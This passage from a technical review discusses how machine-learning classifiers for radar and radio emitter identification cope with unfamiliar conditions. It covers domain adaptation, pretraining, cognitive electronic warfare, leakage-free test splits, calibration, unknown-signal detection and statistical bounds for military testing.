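Pan and colleagues also added the penalties one at a time, with five training receivers and tests on four days. The penalty that makes the receiver harder to identify lowered average accuracy from 75.1 to 72.5 per cent when used alone. Added to the penalty that separates the two halves, it raised accuracy from 76.9 to 77.6 per cent, and all the penalties together gave 79.2 per cent. These figures average five training runs, and the paper does not state the spread, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. For two of the three penalties, the weight Pan and colleagues chose also scored best on unseen receivers in a separate test. Their choice may therefore have benefited from information about the test, a problem Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz warned about.

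The changes in this test were also milder than many real ones. DRIFT's accuracy with five training receivers stayed between 76 and 82 per cent on later days, whereas in other fingerprinting experiments accuracy collapsed from one day to the next. Pan and colleagues describe the testbed's channels as relatively stable, and they first corrected the signals for channel effects. Each receiver also had its own position on the testbed, so the results do not fully separate the effect of changing the hardware from the effect of changing its location.

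Domain generalisation should help when the new domain differs from the training domains in the same way that they differ from one another. For example, a classifier trained on recordings from five ground receivers can learn how receivers vary, but not how a signal changes when an aircraft records it.

### Adapting with unlabelled recordings

Domain adaptation also uses recordings from the new domain. A first patrol with a new receiver can supply thousands of them, but usually without labels. The adversarial version trains a feature network, a label classifier and a discriminator together:

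1. The feature network converts a mixed batch of training and field recordings into lists of features.
2. The label classifier predicts each emitter from the features. Its loss, L_label, counts only the training recordings, because the others have no labels.
3. The discriminator predicts whether each recording came from the training data or the field. Its loss, L_domain, counts every recording.
4. The computer adjusts the label classifier to lower L_label and the discriminator to lower L_domain.
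5. It adjusts the feature network to lower L_label − c · L_domain, where the constant c sets the strength of the adaptation.

The last step rewards features that identify the emitter but hide the domain. A gradient reversal layer implements this step by passing the features to the discriminator unchanged and multiplying the gradient that comes back by −c, where c sets the strength of the reversal. When Pan and colleagues used the same mechanism to hide the identity of the training receivers, accuracy rose from 74.4 per cent at c = 0 to 77.5 per cent at c = 0.1, and fell noticeably when c was 2 or more.

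Even if the discriminator can only guess, the joint error in Ben-David and colleagues' bound can be large, because the procedure may match radio 3's features in the field to radio 7's features in training.

Aligning the feature distributions of training and field signals causes unavoidable errors under label shift, when the proportions of the classes differ between the two sets. For example, threats might make up half of the training signals but only a tenth of the field signals. If the two feature distributions are identical, a classifier that is perfect on the training data will call half of the field signals threats, so at least 40 per cent of all field signals will be false alarms. Alignment also pulls the features of an unseen class towards those of known classes, which makes the new signals harder to reject.

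Adaptation works best when both domains contain the same classes in similar proportions. In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation across FMCW Radar Configurations Using Margin Disparity Discrepancy*, Hernangómez, Bjelaković and colleagues (2022) adapted a radar classifier of human activities to a different radar configuration without labels. It was about as accurate as methods that used a few labelled examples. *Towards Radar Emitter Recognition in Changing Environments with Domain Generalization* (2023) found that even a few unlabelled signals from the new environment significantly improved radar recognition. The paper's own method, which trains on varied simulated noise, had a smaller advantage when competing methods received more of these signals.

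In their review of rival methods, He and colleagues object that developers cannot obtain data from the new conditions before a system is in use. This is a smaller problem for a replacement receiver, which can record friendly and civilian transmitters before a mission, but the objection holds for a reserve mode that the enemy has not yet used.

### Pretraining and a few labels

Labelled examples from the new conditions can correct kinds of shift that unlabelled ones can't, such as when a familiar signal now needs a different label or a new class has to be defined. Since labels are scarce, developers often pretrain a network on a large collection of other signals, then fine-tune it by continuing the training on the few labelled examples they have.

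Ma and colleagues pretrained their network on packets from 42 LoRa devices without using the labels. They made two copies of each packet with different simulated channels and trained the network to give both copies similar features. They then fine-tuned it on ten other devices. With 20 labelled packets per device, pretraining raised accuracy from 25.9 to 77.2 per cent in a line-of-sight test. With 200 packets per device, the pretrained network and one trained from scratch were almost equally accurate.

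Pretraining also raised accuracy on a cheap, unfamiliar receiver from 74.5 to 88.7 per cent when the classifier was trained on 20 labelled packets per device from each of two other receivers. Conditions were favourable because the pretraining collection used the same protocol and included devices of the same models. The labelled packets also came from the original training set-up, so the experiment shows that pretraining reduces the number of labels needed, but it does not show that pretraining extends the range of conditions a well-trained classifier can handle.

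For radar, a similar saving may be possible by pretraining on signals that are easier to collect. In *Radar Signal Recognition through Self-Supervised Learning and Domain Adaptation*, Huang, Denman and colleagues (2025) pretrained networks to reconstruct hidden parts of I/Q recordings, then trained them on one labelled radar signal per class. Compared with the same network without pretraining, accuracy improved by up to 17.5 per cent after pretraining on radar signals and up to 16.3 per cent after pretraining on communication signals. Ma and colleagues' results suggest that such gains would shrink with more labels.

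Another approach is to train a network to measure similarity, so that developers can add a class without retraining. Casterline and colleagues used the triplet loss, which compares an example a with another example p of the same class and an example n of a different class:

loss = max( ‖f(a) − f(p)‖ − ‖f(a) − f(n)‖ + m, 0 )

The function f converts a signal into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and m is a chosen margin. If the matching pair is 0.6 apart, the other pair is 0.9 apart and the margin is 0.5, the loss is 0.2, so training continues to pull the matching pair together or push the other pair apart. To add a new modulation, an analyst can store the embeddings of a few examples and compare later signals with them.

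This flexibility does not necessarily make ordinary classification more accurate. Henneke and Kurth also trained a small classifier on their embeddings of about half of the real bursts. It did about as well as networks trained from scratch on the same bursts, but a network that used periodic patterns in the signals' statistics did better.

### Large pretrained radio models

Since 2025, researchers have extended pretraining to "foundation models", networks trained on large, varied collections of radio data and then adapted to many tasks. *Radio-FM* (2026) lists several that work on raw I/Q samples, including one designed to identify drones and reject unknown signals. *A Comprehensive Survey of Wireless Foundation Models for AI-Native 6G Networks* (2026) argues that these models perform better in unfamiliar surroundings because their features are not tailored to one data set.

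The measured results are more mixed. After pretraining, the *IQFM* model recognised modulations with up to 99.7 per cent accuracy from one labelled example per class. With 50 examples per class, it reached 38.1 per cent on RML2016, a separate collection, and 66.9 per cent in fingerprinting. These were 1.5 and 2.5 times the accuracy of ordinary supervised training. The RML2016 score exaggerates the difficulty of transfer, because the widely used version of that collection includes signals a hundred times weaker than the noise. But the improvement over supervised training was also much smaller there than in fingerprinting.

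In many of these tests, "out-of-distribution" means only that the data set is new to the pretrained model, which then receives labelled examples from it. *WirelessJEPA* (2026), for example, counts identifying four Wi-Fi protocols as an out-of-distribution task, but all the recordings come from one room. A good score would show that the model can learn a new task, but not that the adapted classifier would work in another room.

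*RFPrompt* (2026) studies modulation recognition on real signals that differ from the pretraining data. It found that a large pretrained model's features were not enough by themselves, and that its own method, which adapts the model through learned prompts, was more reliable than retraining only part of the model. Alonso's review of the field, *Wireless Foundation Models* (2026), finds growing evidence that such models learn reusable features, but the evidence varies considerably between tasks and types of test. Studies also differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which design choices help. For now, there is better evidence that large radio models reduce the number of labels a developer needs than that they make classifiers robust to changes after fielding.

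### Learning during a mission

The methods so far finish training before the classifier goes into use. Test-time adaptation keeps adjusting the network during use, with the unlabelled signals it is classifying. One common version pushes the network's class probabilities pₖ towards a single class by lowering their entropy, H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ. For probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.33, and it falls to zero as the larger probability approaches 1. Lowering the entropy can help after a mild shift, when most answers are still right, but it will reinforce the mistake if the network keeps misidentifying a radar.

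Continual learning updates a classifier as new labelled data arrive. The classifier can then adapt to drift and learn new classes, but training on new signals can make it worse at recognising old ones, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. Developers can reduce this effect by mixing stored examples of the old classes into each update.

Cognitive electronic warfare combines such learning with decisions about how to respond. Haigh defines a cognitive system as one that learns after deployment, and argues that in radio "surprise is normal". A rare radar mode may be lethal before a receiver has recorded it several times, so the system should learn from a single observation, with limited computing power and little human supervision. Haigh argues that deep networks can't do this, and therefore proposes training a network before the mission, then freezing it and retraining only its last layer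 or a simpler classifier that uses its features.

In a simple version, the score for class k is wₖ · φ(x), where φ(x) is again the network's scaled feature list. To add a class after one observation x*, the system sets the new class's weights to φ(x*). Later signals with similar features score highly for the new class. This takes almost no computation but does not create new features. If the frozen network gives the new radar nearly the same features as an old one, no last layer will separate them reliably. Haigh also recommends building in knowledge of physics and engineering, which should help most when data are scarce.

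Two DARPA programmes pursued the broader idea of adapting to new threats. DARPA's *BLADE* page describes moving the development of countermeasures from the laboratory to the field. The system was to detect and characterise new radio threats, devise ways to counter them, and judge the result from changes in the signals it could observe. The Adaptive Radar Countermeasures programme (ARC) had a similar goal for radars. According to DARPA, existing aircraft systems must identify a radar before they can choose a preprogrammed response, and this works less well as radars become programmable.

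There is little public evidence of how well these systems work. In 2016, BAE Systems' *DARPA extends cognitive electronic warfare development contract* announced a further $13.3 million for ARC. Mönch's *DARPA’s Adaptive Radar Countermeasures (ARC) project* quotes the company's programme manager as saying that the second phase had countered advanced threats in a "closed-loop test environment", with tests against the most advanced American radars still to come. Casterline and colleagues wrote in 2022 that both programmes had applied machine learning successfully, but gave no figures. None of these accounts shows how often a system countered a radar that its designers had not anticipated.

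### Labels, deception and time

Cognitive systems partly avoid the problem of missing labels by learning from the effects of their own actions. Haigh's design, for example, compares the expected effect of an action with the observed one. If a radar stops tracking an aircraft after the aircraft jams it, the jamming may have worked, even if the system cannot identify the radar. But the crew may have changed the radar's mode for another reason. A pilot also cannot try ten countermeasures against a missile in flight. A receiver that only listens gets no such feedback, and a jammed radar's reaction does not show whether the radar is hostile.

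Learning in use also gives an opponent a way to influence the classifier. Suppose that a system represents a known radar by an average feature list μ, and updates it after every pulse that it attributes to that radar:

μ ← (1 − η)μ + ηφ(x)

If η is 0.05, 14 consecutive decoy pulses with the same features move μ more than halfway to those features, which takes 14 milliseconds at one pulse per millisecond. The opponent has to make the first decoys similar enough for the system to accept them, and can then change them gradually. Reducing η to 0.0005 extends the time to about 1.4 seconds, but slows the response to real changes by the same factor. Haigh's list of goals for testing such systems includes robustness to varied data, but not to deliberately false data.

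A lack of labelled examples may be a bigger obstacle to checking an update than computing time. On a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card, Ma and colleagues' fine-tuning took between 50 seconds and 12 minutes, and classifying a packet took 1.13 milliseconds. At that speed, a system could test an updated classifier on 10,000 stored recordings in about 11 seconds, though an aircraft's processor may be slower. This would show whether the classifier had forgotten its old classes, but not whether it had learned the new one correctly. To be 95 per cent confident that the error rate on a new class is below 1 per cent, a tester needs 299 independent labelled examples, all classified correctly. A system that has learned the class from a single observation has no other examples to test on.

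Haigh proposes testing the learning process before fielding a system, because nobody can test in advance every model the process might produce. Haigh also proposes introducing cognitive features in small steps. One cautious step would be to let a system create a provisional class for a new signal and alert the crew, without changing how it labels known emitters. Decoys could then fill the display with false new classes, but they could not train the system to label a hostile radar as friendly.

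## Measuring performance on unfamiliar data before deployment

Testers can measure how a classifier handles unfamiliar conditions only if they keep some conditions out of the training data, so they have to choose those conditions before training begins. If developers train on every receiver they own, for example, they have no unfamiliar receiver left for the test.

### Listing the expected changes

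Testers start by listing how field data may differ from the training data. For a radar classifier, the list might include a replacement receiver, signals only three times as powerful as the noise, a new coastline, six months of ageing and radar models that enter service later. Each entry needs a number or range where possible, because testers cannot design a test for "weak signals" without knowing how weak the signals are.

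Whether testers need labelled field data depends on how the field data relate to the training data. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026), which studies classifiers that return a short list of possible labels, recommends stating this relationship before relying on a method. If engineers have verified that only the inputs or only the class proportions will change, a method that needs no field labels may be justified. Otherwise, testers need a labelled sample from the field.

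### Holding out whole groups

In a grouped split, all recordings that share a day, a receiver or a site go to the same side, either training or test. The grouping depends on what the testers want to claim:

| Claim | What to keep out of training |
|---|---|
| Works on a later date | Every recording made after a cut-off date |
| Works on a replacement receiver | Every recording from some receivers |
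| Works at a new site | Every recording from some sites |
| Recognises the type of an unfamiliar unit | Every recording of some units of each type |
| Rejects unknown emitters | Every recording of some emitter types |

With the *BladeSEI* collection, a tester could train a classifier on first-day pulses from one receiver channel, then test it separately on pulses from another channel, from the next day and from the heated radios.

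Developers should also choose settings using data from a separate set of receivers or days. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz warned that tuning on the supposedly unseen domain spoils the test. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) adds that the usual definition of such tests does not account for pretrained networks. If a large radio model has already trained on a public collection, testing it on that collection is not a fair test.

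### Finding leaks between recordings

Leakage occurs when test recordings have something in common with the training recordings that field recordings would not. *UniqueShip* (Hashemi, Stout and colleagues, 2026) measured its effect on a network that recognises types of ship from underwater sound. It compared random splits with splits that kept all recordings of a ship, and all background noise from a given day, in either the training set or the test set. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

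| Data set | Classes | Random split | Grouped split |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepShip | 4 | 71.0 | 58.8 |
| VTUAD | 5 | 88.8 | 41.6 |
| UniqueShip | 5 | 82.6 | 66.5 |

The network scored 89.3 per cent on VTUAD's ready-made split, so anyone who uses the data as supplied gets this inflated figure. The grouped score for VTUAD is rough because this version of the collection has only 93 ships, five of them tankers, and a test set with a tenth of the ships can hardly represent tankers.

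Leakage can also change which network looks best. On one form of the UniqueShip recordings, the ViT network beat the Swin network by 4.9 points with a random split. With a grouped split, which tests the networks on new ships, ViT was 0.4 points behind.

The leak was smaller in *EchoHawk* (2026), a study of drone sounds, because the original split already avoided dividing any audio file between the training and test data. *EchoHawk* reports that when the split also kept related recordings and sources together, one classifier's detection rate at a 5 per cent false-alarm rate fell from 93.7 to 87.5 per cent, so it missed about twice as many drones.

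*How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?* (Shulman, 2026) examined radio recordings of two drone models from the public DroneRF collection. The classifier's macro-F1 score fell from 0.74 with a random split to 0.46 when whole recordings were held out. A second version of the comparison gave 0.52. Guessing would score about 0.5, so in both versions the classifier had learned almost nothing that carried over to a new recording.

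A simulation in the same study shows how this happens. Each example had 20 features. Only one carried information about the class, enough for at most 65 per cent accuracy. The other 19 varied between recordings but were unrelated to the class. With eight recordings per class, and differences between recordings twice as large as the noise within them, a random split gave 99.5 per cent accuracy and a grouped split 51.5 per cent. A classifier can easily memorise so few recordings, because by a theorem of Cover's, a linear classifier with 19 features can separate 16 points in general position however they are labelled.

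Testers can look for leaks in several ways:

- They can search for identical recordings. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026), an audit of a widely used archive of time series, found that six of the 550 test series in one data set were exact copies of training series.
- They can find the most similar training recording for each test recording and check whether both come from the same session. This requires session identifiers, which the audit found missing from some data sets.
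- They can train a classifier on parts of the recording that should carry no information. In *BladeSEI*, about a quarter of each stored recording is noise from before and after the pulse. If a network identified the radio from that noise more than one time in twelve, it would have found a clue to the session.

Data preparation can also leak information from the test set into training. *A Deployment-Oriented Framework for Explainable AI-Assisted eBPF/XDP Mitigation at the IoT Edge* (2026), a paper on network security, advises developers to remove duplicates before splitting the data and to calculate rescaling values from the training set alone. It also advises against forcing a comparison that the data cannot support. For instance, DroneRF has only one recording without a drone, so no split can give a leak-free test of drone detection.

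### Changing one factor, then several

Grouped tests show that accuracy falls on a new receiver or day, but not why. To find the cause, testers change one physical factor at a time and hold the rest constant, as Cekic and colleagues did with frequency offsets and echoes. For example, instead of relying on a single score, testers can lower the signal-to-noise ratio in steps and plot accuracy at each step to see where the classifier starts to fail.

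Software can apply most of these changes to stored recordings, but only in ways its developers anticipated. Testers should therefore repeat a few of these changes with real equipment, such as a second receiver or a heated transmitter. They should also test several networks trained with different random seeds, because D'Amour and colleagues found that networks with equal test scores can respond very differently to the same distortion.

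A test for shortcuts changes whatever the classifier might be using instead of the target. *SpurAudio* (2026) does this for sound classifiers that learn from a few examples. In its ordinary test, the background sounds match those of the examples. In a harder version, the backgrounds differ from those of the examples, and in the hardest, they match examples of the wrong classes. Accuracy fell at each step. A tester could similarly mix the same drone recording with different backgrounds, such as traffic, wind and birdsong.

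Changes that do little harm separately can also do serious harm together. Suppose that a classifier is right about 95 per cent of signals in normal conditions, 90 per cent with more noise and 90 per cent with a frequency offset. Its accuracy with both changes could be 85 per cent or 40 per cent, and the only way to find out is to test them together. Testing every combination is seldom possible. With five factors at four levels each, changing one factor at a time takes 16 tests, including the normal condition. Testing every pair of factors adds 90 tests, and the full set of combinations is 1,024. A reasonable compromise is to test all the pairs and a few larger combinations that are likely in the field, such as a distant radar received by a new receiver in hilly terrain.

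### The average and the worst group

For each group g of test recordings, accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of recordings in the group. A report should give it for every group, along with

worst-group accuracy = min over g of acc(g)

*Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) defines a group as a combination of a label and an irrelevant attribute, such as "missile radar, receiver 4". If a classifier scores 97 per cent on each of nine receivers and 40 per cent on the tenth, its average over equally sized groups is 91.3 per cent, even though it is usually wrong on the aircraft that carries the tenth receiver.

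The worst score depends on which groups the testers included. In *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022), classifiers sorted handwritten digits whose colour correlated with the label in most domains, with the correlation reversed in one. They did well in most domains but badly in the reversed one, so the worst score would have looked good if that domain had been left out.

When test recordings are divided into many small groups, the lowest group score tends to be too low by chance. If a classifier's true accuracy is 90 per cent on each of 20 groups, and each group has 50 independent recordings, the lowest of the 20 measured scores will be about 82 per cent on average. Testers should collect new recordings for the lowest-scoring group before they conclude that the classifier performs worse on it.

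### Measuring confidence and abstention

Calibration is agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. To measure it, testers sort the answers into bins by their top probability, for instance 80 to 90 per cent, and calculate the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · | acc_b − conf_b |

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, acc_b is the share of those answers that are correct, conf_b is their mean stated probability, and n is the total number of answers. A program that was right 25 per cent of the time but stated a mean probability of 90 per cent, as in General Simpson's account of the Air Force test, would have an ECE of at least 65 percentage points.

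Testers should calculate the ECE separately for each held-out domain. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) notes that many calibration methods struggle to keep a model calibrated under distribution shift. A low ECE alone does not make a classifier useful. If 90 per cent of signals are harmless, a classifier that labels every signal harmless with 90 per cent confidence has an ECE of zero but detects no threats.

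Some systems may decline to answer. If such a system answers only when its confidence is at least τ, two quantities describe the result:

coverage(τ) = share of recordings that the system answers  
risk(τ) = share of those answers that are wrong

Suppose a classifier makes 100 errors on 1,000 recordings, and 80 of those errors are among its 200 least confident answers. If it declines those 200, coverage is 80 per cent and risk falls from 10 to 2.5 per cent. Declining 200 at random would have left risk at about 10 per cent. Plotting risk against coverage for every τ shows how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Testers should also report the coverage in each domain at the threshold that the fielded system will use. A threshold that declines 5 per cent of familiar recordings might decline half of those from a new receiver, and the crew would have to identify the declined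 recordings by other means.

### Measuring the detection of unknown signals

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises in one number how well a detector of unfamiliar signals works across all thresholds. It equals the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen unknown signal as less familiar than a randomly chosen known one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

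FPR95 is the share of known signals that a detector wrongly flags as unknown at the single threshold where it catches 95 per cent of unknown signals. Some papers swap the groups and report the share of unknown signals that the detector accepts as known when it accepts 95 per cent of known ones, so a report has to specify which version it uses.

A high AUROC can hide poor performance where it matters. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width σ, with centres a distance Δ apart, then, as Shulman shows for drone detection,

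AUROC = Φ( Δ / (σ√2) )  
detection rate = Φ( Φ⁻¹(false-alarm rate) + Δ/σ )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. An AUROC of 0.95 means that Δ/σ is 2.33. Such a detector has an FPR95 of 25 per cent. It detects 50 per cent of unknown signals at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, and 8 per cent of them at 0.01 per cent, which is roughly the rate that the earlier example of rare threats on patrol required. Shulman's measurements on DroneRF show a similar gap. With a random split, the AUROC for drone detection was 0.985, but the detection rate at 1 per cent false alarms averaged only 76 per cent and varied widely between parts of the data.

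The choice of unknown signals matters as much as the choice of metric. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) tests image classifiers on unknown classes that resemble the known ones and, separately, on very different images. It reports both results alongside ordinary accuracy, and uses no unknown images to train networks, set thresholds or choose between versions of a network. It treats calibration error as supporting information that cannot replace directly testing whether a classifier detects unknown images.

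### How many independent trials a test contains

A classifier that makes no errors in a test may still have a substantial error rate. If its true error rate is p, it passes n independent trials without an error with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95 per cent upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a classifier makes no errors in 300 trials, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on its error rate is 0.99 per cent. A common shortcut is 3/n, where n is the number of trials, which gives 1 per cent. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons for assessing operations with no adverse events so far, provided n is above 30. One error in 300 trials would raise the bound to about 1.6 per cent.

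Manufacturers use the formula in reverse to plan a test. Quality Digest gives the number of flawless trials needed as

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

where C is the confidence and R the required success rate. For 95 per cent confidence in a 95 per cent success rate, n is 59. These numbers apply to each group separately. A buyer who wants a bound of 1 per cent on each of ten receivers therefore needs about 3,000 flawless trials.

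All these formulas assume independent trials, as Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, state for the 3/n rule. Clips from the same day share weather, equipment settings and interference, so if the classifier fails on one, it is more likely to fail on the others. A standard correction from survey statistics divides the number of clips n by a factor that depends on the number of clips per day, m, and the correlation ρ between the outcomes of two clips from the same day:

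effective number of trials = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose that testers record 300 clips a day for 10 days, and that the correlation ρ between results on clips from the same day is 0.5. The 3,000 clips are then equivalent to about 20 independent trials, which is 3,000 divided by 1 + 299 × 0.5 = 150.5. If the classifier makes no errors, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on its error rate is about 14 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent for 3,000 independent trials.

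Recording more clips on the same 10 days would hardly help, because even with 30,000 clips the effective number of trials would still be 20. Spreading 3,000 clips over 100 days would raise it to about 194 and lower the bound to 1.5 per cent.

The correction is approximate, and ρ is hard to estimate. A test without errors cannot show whether errors cluster by day, so testers have to take ρ from earlier trials or assume a value. A cautious tester can count each day as one trial. Ten days without an error then give a 95 per cent upper bound of 26 per cent on the share of similar test days that would include an error.

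Published error margins are often calculated as if segments from the same recording were independent. Shulman resampled individual segments to get a 95 per cent interval of 0.44 to 0.47 for the DroneRF score. The true interval is probably much wider, because the segments come from only eight recordings and, under Shulman's own theory, the number of recordings determines the uncertainty.

Training on more varied recordings also helps more than training on longer ones. Hashemi and colleagues found that doubling the number of ships raised accuracy by about 2.5 points, compared with about one point for doubling the hours of sound.

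### Estimating accuracy without labels

Testers can often get recordings from a new site long before anyone has identified the emitters in them, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate accuracy from unlabelled recordings. The simplest method uses the classifier's average confidence as the estimate. For the program in the Air Force test, that estimate would have been far too high.

**Average thresholded confidence** (ATC) counts low-confidence answers instead of averaging confidence. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) set the threshold so that the share of answers below it matches the error rate on labelled data from the training domain. If a classifier errs on 4 per cent of held-back recordings, and 4 per cent of its answers have a confidence below 0.7, the threshold is 0.7. If 15 per cent of its answers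 at the new site fall below 0.7, the estimated error there is 15 per cent. They found ATC two to four times as accurate as earlier methods. ATC assumes that low confidence is related to errors in the same way at both sites, and it counts confident wrong answers as right.

**Accuracy on the line** is a pattern that Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found across many models of photographs, satellite images and pictures from wildlife cameras. Models that did better on familiar data also did better on unfamiliar data, and the relation was close to a straight line after a change of scale:

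Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + b

If a is 1 and b is −1, a model that is 97.7 per cent accurate on familiar data is 84.1 per cent accurate on the new data, and one that is 99.4 per cent accurate on familiar data is 93.3 per cent accurate on the new data. Fitting a and b requires testing several models on labelled data from the new domain. After that, an ordinary test score is enough to predict another model's accuracy there. Miller and colleagues found a weaker relation for some artificial distortions and for tissue images.

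**Agreement on the line** removes the need for new labels. It works as follows:

1. Developers train several networks for the same task.
2. For each pair, they measure how often the two networks give the same answer on familiar recordings and on unlabelled new ones.
3. They fit the line above to these rates of agreement.
4. They insert a network's ordinary test accuracy into the fitted line to predict its accuracy on the new recordings.

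*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) found that, for neural networks, the lines for agreement and accuracy have largely the same slope and offset, but it does not claim that this pattern is universal. Developers can check that the agreement rates form a line before using that line. If all the networks rely on the same shortcut, they can agree and all be wrong.

Recent tests on radar data give little support for methods based on confidence. Zang, Lin and colleagues trained eight networks to detect targets among echoes from the sea, then applied each to 70 sets of measurements taken under other conditions (*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, 2026). When the estimation errors were averaged so that high and low true error rates counted equally, average confidence was off by 32 percentage points and ATC by 27. With five classes instead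 of two, the figures were 38 and about 32. Both methods underestimated the error most when the network's true error rate was highest.

Zang and colleagues propose comparing the network's outputs with the class proportions in the training data. If 10 per cent of the training examples were targets and the network labels 40 per cent of new examples as targets, something has probably gone wrong. Their best version's error estimates were off by 2.2 points with two classes and 6.2 with five. But the comparison is misleading when the true proportions change. If half the training examples were threats but only one in a thousand signals on a patrol is, the basic version would estimate an error of 50 per cent for a perfect classifier. Zang and colleagues also acknowledge that their method can miss errors that leave the proportions unchanged, such as swapping the labels of two radars.

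*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten methods on 29 data sets, mostly of images, using 1,444 trained models. It scored how well each method ranked the models from best to worst on the new data. A score of 1 means a perfect ranking, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. COTT in the table is closely related to Zang's method.

| Test data | What changed | ATC | Agreement | COTT |
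|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Artificial distortions | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | Time and region | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| TerraInc (wildlife) | Camera location | 0.37 | 0.42 | −0.06 |
| Camelyon17 (tissue) | Hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | 0.67 |
| Waterbirds | Background | 0.22 | 0.47 | −0.88 |

All three methods worked on artificial distortions, which earlier papers had used most, but failed on several natural changes. COTT ranked the networks almost exactly backwards on the Waterbirds test, probably because the proportions of the classes changed. The test contains only waterbirds photographed on land, whereas most of the training examples are landbirds. A better network correctly identifies more waterbirds, so its outputs move further from the training proportions.

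Accuracy on the line, the tendency of models that do better on familiar data to also do better on unfamiliar data, is also less dependable than it first appeared. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested 1,800 models on chest X-rays from an unfamiliar hospital system. Across all 71,433 images, the correlation between familiar and unfamiliar accuracy was 0.86. Within a subset of 55,000 images it was −0.60, so models that did better on familiar data tended to do worse on those images. An algorithm had selected the subset by searching for this negative correlation, but the team checked the result on models not used in the search. Random subsets and the most often misclassified images did not show the negative correlation. In a collection of drawings and photographs, the largest subset that showed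 it was only 6 per cent of the images.

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) derives when a change of data exposes reliance on a shortcut. It shows that such a change removes "accuracy on the line", the pattern in which models that do better on familiar data also do better on unfamiliar data. It also finds that most popular benchmarks do not contain such a change. Mislabelled training data can reverse the pattern. Under the conditions that *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) analyses, adding data with some wrong labels lowers the error on familiar data and raises it on unfamiliar data. Military analysts who label intercepted signals from incomplete intelligence may well produce such data.

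These estimates can still help testers decide where to collect labels first. They cannot replace the labels, because a low estimated error may mean either that the classifier works or that it is wrong with high confidence.

### Threats that no test set contains

The 14 per cent bound from the ten-day trial applies to future days that resemble those ten. No number of trials on known radars gives a bound for an enemy's reserve mode, because that mode is not a random draw from the radars that testers could record.

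Grouped tests do offer a guarantee against a weaker opponent, one who can only change how often each tested condition occurs. If condition d makes up a share w_d of field signals and the classifier's error rate there is R_d, then

total error = Σ_d w_d R_d ≤ max over d of R_d

so the overall error can't exceed that of the worst group. *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods* (2022) describes earlier theory that restricts an adversary to such mixtures, and calls it less realistic than an analysis without the restriction. A new waveform is not a mixture of old ones, and the classifier's error on it can be higher than on any tested group.

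Withheld emitter types, like the withheld modulations in the Xidian study, can partly substitute for unknown threats. The number of types limits what testers can conclude, however many pulses they record. If the classifier flags all of 20 withheld types, the upper bound on its failure rate for a further type is again 14 per cent. This bound holds only if the further type resembles a random draw from the same population. A radar designer may choose signals close to those of a harmless emitter, so results for the withheld types that most resemble known ones are more informative than the average.

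Choosing the types by date is more realistic. For example, testers could train a classifier only on radars known before 2020 and test it on those that analysts identified later. The test would include changes that real opponents made for their own reasons, but it would still leave out modes that remain secret.

Testers can also ask a red team, a separate group that plays the opponent, to design signals that defeat the classifier. With a software-defined radio, the team could change a known radar's pulse intervals or imitate a civilian transmitter, within the limits of what a working radar can send. Any signal that the classifier mislabels shows a weakness. If the team finds none, how much that result means depends on the team's skill, the number of signals it tried and whether it could see the classifier's outputs, so a report should state all three. Testers cannot calculate a representative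 error rate from the results, because the team chose its signals instead of sampling them. Once developers have trained the classifier on these signals, they are no longer unfamiliar, so the next test needs new ones.

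## Testing and fielding decisions in the military

Militaries use test results to decide whether to field a classifier for a stated purpose. They usually collect these results in stages, starting with stored recordings in a laboratory and ending with ordinary crews on realistic missions. The later stages are more realistic but allow fewer trials, so testers can try most of the unfamiliar signals only in the early stages.

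The US Department of Defense divides testing into developmental testing, which helps engineers find and fix faults, and operational testing, which shows whether the system works for its users. Its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) advises programmes on developmental testing, and its *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets procedures for operational testing.

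### From stored recordings to real missions

Stored recordings are the cheapest test material. Testers can run thousands of trials and withhold from training all recordings from particular receivers, days or emitter types, but these tests do not show how the classifier behaves on the equipment that will carry it.

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, a signal generator feeds simulated signals into the real receiver, which processes them with its own electronics and software. This exposes the distortion the receiver adds and any change after a restart. It also shows whether compressing the network to fit an aircraft's processor reduced its accuracy, an effect that testers should consider, according to the manual.

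The generator can also imitate a crowded band. If 40 radars each send 1,000 pulses a second at random times, and each pulse lasts 5 microseconds, about a third of the pulses will overlap with another. A network trained on one transmitter at a time, as in *BladeSEI*, has not been trained on such a mixture. Testers can also simulate an enemy's reserve mode based on an analyst's guess, which they might not want to transmit in the open. But the guess may be wrong, and signals sent through a cable lack the echoes that hills would add.

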